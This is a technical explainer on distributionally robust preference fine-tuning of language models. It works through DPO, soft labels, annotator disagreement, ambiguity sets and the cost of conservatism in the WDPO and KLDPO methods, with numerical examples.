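# Conservatism in distributionally robust fine-tuning: what guarding against uncertain preferences costs, and how to limit the cost

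## Fine-tuning on preferences, and what it means to do so robustly

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Annotators, who may be people or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and label the one they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. These labels are unreliable because annotators make mistakes, disagree with one another, and may have different tastes from the people who end up using the model. Distributionally robust methods therefore train for the worst case among many data distributions close to the one the annotators supplied. WDPO and KLDPO guard against changes in the data as a whole, while DPO-PRO guards only against wrong labels. If the supplied data were sound, the model learns less from them than it could have, and this loss is the method's conservatism.

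### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. Learning from such labels takes some assumption about how they arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden numerical quality, its reward r, and makes the annotator's choice depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

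P(annotator prefers y₁) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses one reward function for everybody, so it cannot represent two groups of annotators with opposite tastes.

In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels. They then train the language model to earn high reward, less a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference fine-tuning. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. The best policy under the penalised objective has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term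 that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the margin:

h = β [log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))]

Here π_θ is the model in training, and σ(h) is the model's implied probability that an annotator prefers y₁. The Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss on a pair is −log σ(h) if the annotator preferred y₁, and −log σ(−h) if the annotator preferred y₂.

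Training starts from the reference policy, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, whatever its label. At a margin of 2, the loss falls to 0.13 if the label agrees with the margin and rises to 2.13 if it doesn't. Rafailov and colleagues note that the update gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it gives a mislabelled pair the most weight when the model has ordered it correctly.

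### Soft labels

With a label of "y₁, certainly", the loss keeps falling as h grows, and no finite margin is ever large enough. A soft label q replaces the verdict with an estimated probability that y₁ is the preferred response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the obvious way to get one, which is to take the share of annotators who voted for y₁. A developer can also query a model judge several times and average its answers, or put a reward model's two scores through the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss on a pair then mixes the two cases:

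L(h) = −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h)

Its slope with respect to h is σ(h) − q. The slope is negative while σ(h) lies below q and positive above it, so the loss has a single lowest point, where σ(h) = q, or

h = log(q/(1 − q))

For q = 0.8, the target is h = log 4, or 1.39. The loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 at h = 0 and 0.65 at h = 3. For q = 0.5, the target is h = 0, which keeps the relative odds of the two responses the same as under the reference policy.

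When β is small, a margin of 1.39 represents a large change in the model. If β is 0.1, it means that training has multiplied the odds of y₁ against y₂ by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Such factors are less outlandish than they look, because the probability of a whole response is the product of many word-by-word probabilities. If the true value of q is 0.7, the right factor is about five thousand, so a modest error in q leads to a large change in the model.

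### Three parts of the data, and how each can mislead

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DPO-PRO, represents the process behind a preference dataset as the product of a distribution of prompts, a policy that writes two responses to each prompt, and a preference distribution that produces the label.

Each factor can be wrong at deployment. The prompts may come from a pool that does not resemble what users ask. The responses may come from a different model, since developers often reuse public datasets. Even when they come from the reference policy, the model moves away from that policy during training and ends up writing kinds of text that no annotator compared. The labels may not reflect what users want. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper,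 describes a case where labeling is hard. The prompt is a goal such as "prioritize older individuals", the responses are candidate reward functions for deciding whom health workers should phone, and the annotator has to predict the allocation each function would produce.

Kim and colleagues argue that robust fine-tuning should guard against uncertainty in the preference labels rather than in the prompts and responses. They reason that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and that uncertainty about both shrinks as data accumulate, whereas more data will not settle what people prefer. This holds for sampling error, but collecting more prompts from the same pool only improves the estimate of that pool. It doesn't ensure that future users will send similar prompts.

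"Noisy labels" also covers several different problems. One is random error, such as a wrong click or a choice that the same person would make differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this, in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Leaving aside the option of calling the two responses about equal, this is the rate we would expect if each person had an 80% chance of choosing one particular response in every pair and chose independently each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A soft label of 0.8 may therefore be a fair description of a single annotator. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency varied smoothly across the annotators of the PluriHarms dataset, with no separate cluster of bad annotators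 to remove, so the problem doesn't seem to come from a few careless people.

Annotators can also disagree because their preferences really differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) categorized the reasons for disagreement and found differences over length, format, taste in creative requests, and whether and how a model should refuse. When several annotators share a dissenting view, it is unlikely to come from a slip. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore kept only items with at least four annotations, since a lone dissenter among three may just have misclicked.

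It is hard to say how much of the observed disagreement is real in this sense. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items. On the 2,885 items where each group was internally unanimous, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha interprets this as a difference between the groups, and it may well be one. But if all four people had independently chosen y₁ with probability 0.8 on every pair, with no difference between the groups, they would still have given opposite verdicts in about 11% of the unanimous cases, ignoring ties, so we can't tell from the 9.2% alone whether the groups differ.

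Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this is a general limit. Anonymous either-or votes show the overall balance of opinion but not its source. An even split could come from people who all choose at random, from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from people who find the responses equally good but have to pick one. Asking the same annotator twice distinguishes the first two cases. If q = 0.8, two different people will disagree 32% of the time, whether everyone chooses y₁ with 80% probability or four in five people always choose it and the rest never do. One person asked twice will also give different answers 32% of the time in the first population, but never in the second. Letting annotators abstain identifies those who are indifferent. The proofs assume that a person's two answers are independent given their settled views, which would not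 hold if people remembered their first answer, and Saravanan and colleagues tested the results only on synthetic data. Most datasets contain one anonymous vote per person, and a training method that receives only q has to treat error and dissent alike.

Preferences can also change between training and use. Every label may have been correct when the annotator gave it, in which case cleaning the labels would not help. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced WDPO and KLDPO, where users may live in another region, differ in age or background from the annotators, or use the model after tastes have changed. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) simulated 100 time steps of 20 comparisons each, during which the true preferences changed, and found that a variant of DPO built for such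 drift did better than standard DPO.

### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Ordinary training picks the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the observed data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) picks the parameters whose average loss is lowest under the worst distribution in a set:

min over θ of [max over P in Q of E_P(loss of θ)]

Q is the ambiguity set. In the methods discussed here, it contains every distribution P within a distance ρ, the radius, of the observed one, so a radius of 0 gives ordinary training. The inner maximisation is usually described as an adversary who sees the model and then chooses the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces DRO to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. Robust optimization, a stricter related method that dates from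 1973, prepares for the single worst outcome in a set and ignores probabilities, which can make it too conservative for practical use. This concern drew researchers to DRO, which is less conservative.

What the adversary can do depends on the distance, and four are common.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of an example's new weight to its old one. It is infinite if P gives any weight to an example that is not in the data, so the adversary can only reweight the observed examples.

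The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each example's weight, and in the form relevant here it too permits only reweighting. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, with an average of 0.5. A chi-squared radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise the weight of the worst example from 25% to 39% by lowering the others. This raises the average loss to 0.67, and robust training minimises this higher average.

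Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move up to a tenth of the total probability, in principle anywhere, including onto unseen prompts and responses. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature confines the adversary to the observed points.

Wasserstein distance measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of sand. The adversary can move many examples a short distance or a few examples a long distance. With text, someone has to decide what counts as a short distance, and how far a pair is from the same pair with its label reversed.

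An adversary who can only reweight the dataset cannot reverse the label of a pair that occurs once with a definite label, and can only make that pair count for more or less. Labels can be reversed if the adversary can move examples, or if the ambiguity set surrounds a soft label strictly between 0 and 1, which already gives both verdicts some probability.

### Conservatism as a quantity

Kim and colleagues call an update overly conservative when guarding against irrelevant cases slows improvement on the data that the model does meet. To measure this, train one model in the ordinary way and another robustly with radius ρ, then test both on fresh data from the original, unshifted distribution:

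conservatism = loss of the robust model − loss of the ordinary model

For the earlier pair with q = 0.8, ordinary training aims for a margin of 1.39, which gives a loss of 0.50. Suppose a robust method stops at a margin of 0.5 instead. If 0.8 is the true probability, the robust model's loss is 0.57, so its conservatism on this pair is 0.07. If the true probability is 0.6, the robust model's loss is 0.67 and the ordinary model's is 0.78, so caution avoids a loss of about 0.1, more than the 0.07 it added in the first case. A margin of 0.5 is therefore too small if the true probability is 0.8 but close to ideal if it is 0.6, and the training data may not show which is correct.

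If ordinary training has reached its minimum, the difference cannot be negative on the training data, because no lower loss is available there. It can be negative on fresh data, because the ordinary model may have overfitted and robust training may have limited the overfitting. Experiments often report accuracy, win rates or reward instead of loss. The comparison is the same, but the sign is reversed because higher values are better.

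People also call a model conservative when it hedges, adds warnings or refuses requests, but a model can be conservative in one sense without being conservative in the other. If annotators consistently preferred hedged answers, a model that is highly conservative in the sense used here would hedge less than an ordinary one, because it would have learned less of what they preferred.

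## Why guarding against the worst case makes a model too cautious

Robust training gives up average performance because the adversary penalises uneven losses. A model that does very well on most examples but badly on a few gives the adversary more to exploit than one that is mediocre everywhere. Operations researchers met this trade-off in stock-keeping and investment, and the title of a 2004 paper by Bertsimas and Sim, "The price of robustness", describes it well. The same trade-off applies to any model trained by minimising a loss.

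### The penalty on uneven losses

Suppose a model has losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ on n examples, with mean m and standard deviation s. The adversary multiplies the weight of example i by 1 + uᵢ. The weights must still add up to one, so the changes uᵢ average zero, and a chi-squared radius of ρ requires the average of uᵢ² to be at most ρ. The reweighted loss is then

m + average of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − m)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, which here is √ρ · s. The adversary reaches this limit by changing each weight in proportion to the example's excess loss, with uᵢ = √ρ(ℓᵢ − m)/s. Hence

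worst-case loss = m + √ρ · s

The formula is exact as long as no weight would be negative. The weight on the example with the lowest loss reaches zero first, so the condition is √ρ(m − ℓ_min) ≤ s. For the earlier four examples, whose losses run from 0.1 to 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.52, the formula gives the same 0.67 at a radius of 0.1. It stays exact up to a radius of 1.72, where the adversary gives the lowest-loss example zero weight. Beyond that, it overstates the worst case. At a radius of 4 it gives 1.55, although no example has a loss above 1.4.

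*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) shows that, in the units used here, the formula never understates the worst case and overstates it by at most ρ times the range of the losses. Kuhn and colleagues show that other smooth divergences behave similarly when the radius is small. For the KL divergence, the penalty is √(2ρ) · s.

For example, policy A might have a mean loss of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.60, and policy B a mean loss of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Ordinary training would select A, which has the lower mean loss. The worst-case losses are 0.50 + 0.60√ρ for A and 0.60 + 0.20√ρ for B. Both equal 0.65 at √ρ = 0.25, or ρ = 0.0625, and above that radius robust training selects B. If the data do not shift, B's mean loss is 0.10 higher than A's, and this excess is the loss due to conservatism. A radius of 0.0625 is not large,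 since it corresponds to changing the weights of examples by about 25%.

This comparison also evaluates each policy under its own worst-case distribution. The distribution that lowers a policy to 0.65 puts extra weight on the examples where that policy does badly, so no single distribution would lower both A and B to 0.65 unless they fail on the same examples.

### A little robustness is cheap

Choosing B over A raises the mean loss a lot because there is no option in between. A model's parameters can change gradually, so the first steps towards robustness raise it very little. The mean loss is flat at the ordinary optimum, so a small step away raises it only in proportion to the square of the step. The spread of the losses is usually not flat there, so the same step reduces it in direct proportion to the step's size. With the penalty √ρ · s, the size of the step is proportional to √ρ. Cutting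 a small radius ρ to a quarter therefore halves the reduction in spread but cuts the increase in mean loss by three-quarters.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a result of this kind for a version that penalizes the adversary for moving away from the observed data instead of setting a hard limit. A larger value of the parameter δ weakens the penalty, which means more robustness. On new data, this reduces the variance of the reward by an amount proportional to δ and the expected reward by an amount proportional to δ².

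In practice, robustness can reduce variance far more than it reduces expected utility. In one test, Gotoh and colleagues spread an investment over ten industry portfolios using only 50 months of returns, and estimated performance on new data by refitting on resampled data. Every level of robustness lowered the expected utility, but setting δ to 3 lowered it by only 0.07% while cutting the variance by 42%. Beyond a δ of about 5, further increases reduced the variance less and the expected utility more. In another test, a classifier for breast cancer diagnosis, a δ of 0.2 cut the variance by 33% and improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1%, so conservatism was negative. Gotoh and colleagues attribute such gains to the limited size of the dataset, and show that this effect can raise or lower average performance and vanishes as data accumulate.

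Lower variance matters even to someone who only cares about the average loss, because the spread of the losses determines how much a shift can raise that average. The theorem assumes that the reward is strictly concave in the parameters, which is not true of a neural network, and it covers only small values of δ. The argument from flatness requires only a smooth optimum, so it should carry over to language models for small enough radii, but it does not establish how small they must be.

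### A radius larger than the real shift

Nobody knows in advance how far the data will shift, so a radius chosen for safety can be too large. A common method in robust optimization is to make the ambiguity set just large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio test, these levels corresponded to δ values of 55, 58 and 63, while a sensible range was about 2 to 5. Gotoh and colleagues place the resulting portfolios in the "extremely conservative" region. In three later periods of 50 months, these portfolios had low variance but gave up a substantial amount of expected utility.

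Such a set is too cautious partly because it has to cover every way the estimated distribution could be wrong, and most of these do not affect the decision. Suppose the data fall into 50 categories. Under the standard large-sample approximation, a chi-squared set that contains the true distribution with 95% confidence needs a radius of about 66/n, while a 95% upper limit on the mean loss of one fixed policy needs only about 2.7/n. Using the larger radius makes the penalty on the standard deviation about five times as large as a single fixed policy requires. A developer who chooses among many policies needs a radius between the two.

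Even a radius of the right size overstates the harm if the shift goes in a harmless direction. A shift of size r changes the mean loss by √r · s · c, where c is the correlation between the changes in weight and the losses. Robust training assumes that c is 1. If a shift of size 0.0625 has a correlation of 0.3 with A's losses, it raises A's mean loss from 0.50 to 0.545, which is still well below B's mean loss of 0.60 before any shift. The adversary chooses the shift that raises the loss most, but a real change in the mix of users isn't chosen that way. Its correlation with the losses may well be positive, because new users are often people whom the training data covered poorly, but it is very unlikely to be 1.

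### Distributions that nobody expects

Which distributions the ambiguity set includes matters as much as how many. The oldest example is Scarf's problem of how much stock to order, usually described in terms of a newsvendor who buys papers in the morning and cannot return the unsold ones. The newsvendor knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand, so the ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. In the worst of these distributions, demand can take only two values.

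Suppose a newsvendor buys newspapers for 4 each and sells them for 5, and daily demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 57.7. One distribution that fits has no customers on one day in four and 133 on every other day. Each newspaper then sells with a probability of at most 75%, so it brings in at most 3.75 on average, which is less than it cost. The robust decision, given by Scarf's rule, is therefore to order nothing. But demand spread evenly between 0 and 200 has the same mean and standard deviation. If that is the true distribution, the best order is 40 newspapers, and the robust newsvendor misses out on an average profit of 20. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) cites earlier work which found that Scarf's rule does poorly under likelier patterns of demand.

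A few weeks of sales records would rule out the two-point distribution. Kuhn and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to sets of distributions within some distance of the observed data. But Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) point out in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* that the worst distribution in many of these sets also consists of a few isolated points, even when the true distribution is continuous.

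The chosen distance can place a wrong distribution closer to the observed data than the true one, so that the uncertainty set includes the wrong one first. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with a photograph that has lost some of its contrast. The observed data are the shares of pixels at each of 256 grey levels, and the truth is the same picture with its contrast intact. A third picture is so dark that it shows almost nothing. The KL divergence from the observed picture is 5.05 for the true picture and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL-based set wide enough to include the true picture also includes the dark one. The KL divergence compares the shares one grey level at a time and ignores that level 100 looks almost the same as level 101. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar the levels are, and it is 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one.

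A set can also contain many irrelevant distributions and still miss the true one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) note in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a KL set around a finite sample never contains a continuous distribution, whatever its radius, because it allows only reweighting of the sample points. Text is not continuous, but it poses much the same problem because most future prompts will differ from every prompt in the training data. A larger radius would then make training more cautious without adding any distribution that includes the new prompts.

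### Outliers and wrong labels

The adversary raises the weight of an example in proportion to its excess loss, and an example can have a high loss because its label is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a preference dataset are wrong, and consider a simple model that gives every pair the same margin h in favour of the better response. The wrong labels limit the margin even in ordinary training, which settles where σ(h) = 0.95, at a margin of 2.94. Mislabelled pairs have the highest losses at any positive margin, so an adversary with a chi-squared radius of 0.1 raises their share of the total weight from 5% to 12%. Robust training therefore settles where σ(h) = 0.88, at a margin of 2.00, and the loss on correctly labelled pairs rises from 0.05 to 0.13. KLDPO, described in the next section, also gives more weight to pairs with high losses.

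"Robust" in DRO means the opposite of what it means in much of statistics. Kuhn and colleagues trace the term "distributional robustness" to the statistician Peter Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that make good decisions when the data contain outliers. These methods reduce the influence of extreme examples, and Kuhn and colleagues report that many of them are equivalent to training on the best distribution in an ambiguity set instead of the worst. Huber's methods assume that part of the training data is already corrupted, so the true distribution should give lower losses than the training data, while DRO assumes that the training data are sound and the corruption comes later.

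A high loss, like a soft label, can reflect either a labeling error or a sincere disagreement. If the 5% of pairs with the highest losses were all the mislabeled ones, discarding them would remove every wrong label. But if they came from a minority with different, sincere preferences, discarding them would remove that minority's preferences from the training data, when a developer would want robust training to give them more weight.

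### Caution that buys no accuracy

Reweighting single examples may offer no protection if the goal is accuracy. If each mistake scores 1 and each correct answer scores 0, a classifier with an error rate e has a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)), so its worst-case error rate is e + √(ρe(1 − e)), up to a maximum of 100%. At a radius ρ of 0.1, an error rate of 10% becomes 19.5%, and an error rate of 12% becomes 22.3%. The order of the two classifiers stays the same at every radius, because the adversary can only move weight from correct answers to mistakes, and it can reach a higher error rate when there are more mistakes to begin with.

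The classifier with the best ordinary accuracy therefore also has the best worst-case accuracy over such a set. Robust training still changes the model, because training minimises a smooth loss like −log σ(h) rather than the number of mistakes, and it may improve the worst case of that loss. But lowering accuracy on the observed distribution never improves worst-case accuracy. The argument fails if the adversary can only reweight whole groups of examples. A classifier with a 10% error rate overall may be wrong 40% of the time for one group, and a classifier with a 12% error rate in every group would then be safer.

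The example also shows why the measure of caution matters. Tsang and Shehadeh note that the literature has no universally accepted definition of conservatism. Some researchers measure it by the size of the ambiguity set, and others by the worst-case value that the method reports. Here both grow with the radius, but a developer who picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate picks the same one at every radius, so a larger radius does not reduce accuracy.

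### Losses that no model could avoid

The worst-case criterion measures how high a loss is without accounting for how low it could have been. Suppose that annotators split evenly on half of the pairs in a dataset, and that 95% of them agree on the other half. The lowest possible loss is 0.69 on the split pairs and 0.20 on the clear ones. Policy C has a loss of 0.70 on the split pairs and 0.45 on the clear ones, while policy D has 0.75 and 0.20. D is clearly better on the observed data, with an average loss of 0.475 against 0.575.

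If the ambiguity set allows any mixture of the two kinds of pairs, the adversary puts all the weight on the split pairs, where both policies have their highest losses, and robust training selects C. Compared with D, C has a loss 0.05 lower on the split pairs, where almost nothing remains to be learned, but 0.25 higher on the pairs where the annotators' preference is clear. Robust training selects C whenever the adversary can raise the share of split pairs above 83%. D would do much better if policies were compared by regret, which is the gap between a policy's loss and the lowest possible loss in the same scenario. D's regret is never more than about 0.06, while C's can be 0.25.

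This matters particularly for preference data because disagreement between annotators sets a minimum loss that varies from pair to pair. An adversary that selects for high loss will therefore often find disagreement rather than a weakness in the model.

### What the caution buys

The main argument for worst-case training is that ordinary training makes the policy it selects look better than it is. When a developer tries many policies and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss, that measurement is probably low partly by luck, and the policy's loss on new data tends to be higher than measured. Researchers call this the optimizer's curse. Policies whose losses have a large spread are more likely to score well by luck, so penalizing the spread counteracts the curse.

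The worst-case loss also comes with a guarantee that the average training loss lacks. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if a Wasserstein set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the worst-case loss over the set is an upper limit on the chosen policy's true expected loss, with at least 95% confidence. Duchi and Namkoong obtain a similar guarantee, up to a small error term, from a chi-squared set whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also construct a problem in which the excess loss of the robust solution shrinks like log(n)/n, while that of ordinary training shrinks like 1/√n. Ignoring constants, these rates give about 0.001 and 0.01 with 10,000 examples. They acknowledge that robust training is less efficient in other cases, such as classical estimation problems where the assumed model is correct. In their classification experiments, robust training improved performance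 on rare classes, where ordinary training tends to do poorly, and slightly reduced it on common ones.

The benefit is clearest when a harmful shift occurs. Suppose a shift of size 0.25 occurs in policy A's worst direction. A's mean loss rises from 0.50 to 0.80, whereas no shift of that size can raise B's above 0.70. B's mean loss is then at least 0.10 lower than A's, while without a shift it is 0.10 higher. If this shift and no shift are the only two possibilities, B is better on average whenever the chance of the shift is above one half. If the shift leaves B's loss at 0.60, B is better whenever that chance is above one third.

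How excessive this caution is depends on the amount of data. With 36 examples, the standard error of A's mean loss is 0.10, so A's measured lead over B could easily be luck. At the radius where robust training switches to B, the penalty on A is 0.15, or 1.5 standard errors, which is a reasonable allowance for sampling error alone. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.006, and the same penalty is 25 standard errors. Sampling error cannot justify that much caution, so a developer who chooses such a radius with a large preference dataset needs a reason to expect a shift.

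## Robustness to shifts in the whole data distribution

WDPO and KLDPO put prompts, responses and labels into one ambiguity set, so the adversary may change any of them. Xu and colleagues presented both methods at NeurIPS 2025 as protection for models whose users have different preferences from the annotators. Finding the exact worst case at every training step is impractical for a language model, so each method trains on an approximation. The approximation determines which shifts the model is protected against, and for WDPO these differ a good deal from the shifts that the exact objective covers.

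### The two objectives

Let z = (x, y₁, y₂, c) be one labelled comparison, where c is 1 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0 if the annotator preferred y₂. The observed distribution P₀ is the product of the three factors described earlier, for prompts, responses and labels. With ℓ(z; θ) as the ordinary DPO loss on one comparison, the objectives are:

WDPO: min over θ of [max of E_P ℓ(z; θ) over all P with Wasserstein distance from P₀ at most ρ]

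KLDPO: min over θ of [max of E_P ℓ(z; θ) over all P with KL divergence from P₀ at most ρ]

In training, the n observed comparisons stand in for P₀. The usual way to solve a min-max problem is to alternate between a step for the adversary and a step for the model. Xu and colleagues point out that this doesn't work directly here, because the adversary's distribution has no parameters to adjust and the developer has no data from the shifted distributions.

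### WDPO: a penalty on sensitivity to the input

Suppose the adversary moves comparison i by a small amount δᵢ. The loss then changes by about gᵢ · δᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. WDPO uses a Wasserstein distance of order 2, which limits the root-mean-square length of the moves to ρ. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument used earlier for the chi-squared set applies again, and the largest possible rise in the average loss is

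ρ × √(average of ‖gᵢ‖²)

WDPO adds this penalty to the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues justify it with a general theorem on Wasserstein sets. If the radius shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty shrinks at the same rate, while the approximation error shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible. This guarantee doesn't hold if the radius stays fixed as the data grow, because a curved loss can rise above its linear approximation.

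The code that Xu and colleagues describe departs further from the exact objective. Tokens are discrete and have no gradient, so the code uses the gradient with respect to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. An adversary that changes embeddings can produce inputs that no user could type. The preference label has no embedding, so it stays fixed. WDPO as implemented therefore guards against small changes in the text of a comparison but not against changes in which response is preferred, even though the method was meant to handle changing preferences.

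They also replace the root-mean-square gradient with the average squared gradient, because a GPU handles only a few comparisons at a time and a root-mean-square over so few would be noisy. They argue that the new penalty is at least as large as the old one because √t ≤ t, where t is the average squared gradient, but that inequality holds only for t ≥ 1. Suppose four comparisons have gradients of length 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. The root-mean-square is 0.53 and the average square is 0.28, so with ρ = 0.1 the original penalty is 0.053 and the one they ran is 0.028.

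Gradient norms below 1 are quite possible in Xu and colleagues' experiments with Llama models, which used a β of 0.01. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the log-ratio difference multiplied by β and by a factor of at most 1. At a margin of 0 that factor is 0.5, so the loss gradient has a norm above 1 only if the gradient of the log-ratio difference has a norm above 200. Xu and colleagues do not report these norms.

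The squared penalty can be interpreted as the net gain of an adversary that has no fixed budget but has λ‖δ‖² subtracted from its gain for each move δ. The best move then has a net gain of ‖g‖²/(4λ), which is the squared penalty with ρ = 1/(4λ). Here ρ controls how strongly larger moves are discouraged, rather than setting a maximum distance. The distance the adversary moves grows with the gradients and depends on the scale of the embeddings and of the loss. Xu and colleagues used ρ values from 50 to 100 for GPT-2, a small older model, and values of 0.005 and 0.01 for Llama models, but these values do not show how large a shift the model can withstand.

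The penalty may not make a model more cautious. On a correctly ordered pair, the gradient of the loss has length σ(−h) × ‖∇h‖, where h is the margin and ∇h is its sensitivity to the input. Training can shrink this product by making the margin less sensitive to wording. In the extreme case, the model is identical to the reference policy and its margin is 0 for every input. But training can also shrink the product by raising the margin, because σ(−h) falls from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.05 at a margin of 3. A larger margin can therefore reduce the penalty if sensitivity doesn't rise as fast as σ(−h) falls.

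### KLDPO: more weight on high losses

The worst distribution in a KL set around the observed data has a known form. It gives comparison i a weight proportional to

exp(ℓᵢ/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour high losses. Xu and colleagues subtract the average loss from ℓᵢ, but this cancels once the weights are scaled to add up to one. In the exact objective, τ depends on the radius: it takes whatever value puts the weights at a KL divergence of exactly ρ from the observed data. KLDPO skips this calculation and treats τ as a fixed setting.

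If four pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.0, a temperature of τ = 1 gives them weights of 0.09, 0.11, 0.17 and 0.62, compared with 0.25 each in ordinary training. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is 0.32, which is the radius that τ = 1 implies here. If all four losses were half as large, the same temperature would imply a radius of only 0.08. With τ fixed, the adversary therefore gets stronger as the losses spread out. At the start of training every loss is 0.69, so the weights are equal and KLDPO takes the same first step as DPO.

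KLDPO also computes the weights within each batch instead of over the whole dataset. The experiments used batches of 64 or 128 comparisons. For the Llama models, each batch was spread over several GPUs, so Xu and colleagues added a step that gathers the losses from all GPUs before computing the weights. A single batch will usually miss the worst comparisons in the dataset, so the adversary is weaker than the exact one at the same temperature.

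The fourth pair's loss of 2.0 means that the model's margin is 1.85 in favour of the response that the annotator rejected. If the label is right, the model can learn more from this pair than from any other, but if it is wrong, KLDPO trains mostly on an error. The effect on the model is even more uneven than the weights, because the loss also has a steeper slope for high-loss pairs. The fourth pair supplies 50% of the total push on the margins in ordinary DPO and 81% in KLDPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. DPO, which also draws on distributionally robust optimization but aims at noise already present in the training data.

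The cost of wrong labels can be worked out for the simple model used earlier, which gives every pair the same margin h in favour of the better response. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, each wrong label has a loss exactly h higher than a right one, because −log σ(−h) exceeds −log σ(h) by h. KLDPO therefore multiplies the weight of a wrong label, relative to a right one, by exp(h/τ). Training settles where the margin matches the reweighted labels, which gives

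h = τ/(1 + τ) × log((1 − ε)/ε)

The first factor is the shrinkage due to robustness, and the second is the margin that ordinary training would reach. With 5% wrong labels, the ordinary margin is 2.94. KLDPO reduces it to 1.47 at a temperature of 1, to 0.27 at 0.1, and to 0.015 at 0.005. This caution would be appropriate if the 5% instead came from annotators who sincerely held a minority preference, and people with that preference made up a much larger share of the users than of the annotators.

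### What a temperature of 0.005 does

Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.005, among other settings, for their Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They do not report the resulting weights, but a hypothetical batch illustrates how sensitive the weights are. Suppose 127 of the 128 comparisons in a batch have the same loss and the other has a loss 0.03 higher. Equal weighting would give that comparison 0.8% of the total weight.

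| Temperature τ | Llama model trained at this setting | Weight relative to each other pair | Share of the batch's total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1B | 1.35 | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 1B | 1.8 | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | 8B | 20 | 14% |
| 0.005 | 3B and 8B | 403 | 76% |

A loss gap of 0.03 is small. Near a margin of 0, it corresponds to a margin difference of about 0.06. With β at 0.01, this is a difference of 6 in the log-ratios, which a 300-token response can accumulate if the probability of each token changes by about 2%. If the losses in a real batch differ by this much or more, a step at τ = 0.005 trains almost entirely on one or a few comparisons, and the other hundred or so barely affect it.

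Different pairs dominate at different steps, since a pair loses its weight as soon as its loss falls to the level of the others. Over many steps, such training comes close to minimising the highest loss in each batch. Easy pairs stop receiving updates once their losses fall slightly below the rest, so their margins cannot grow much larger than those of the other pairs. A pair that the model never learns to order as labelled, perhaps because the label is wrong, keeps receiving most of the weight each time it reappears.

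### Which shifts the sets contain

Kim and colleagues object that joint ambiguity sets make training cautious about prompts and responses that are unlikely to matter. KLDPO uses a KL set, which only reweights the prompts that the developer collected, so for KLDPO the objection cannot be that the adversary introduces strange new prompts.

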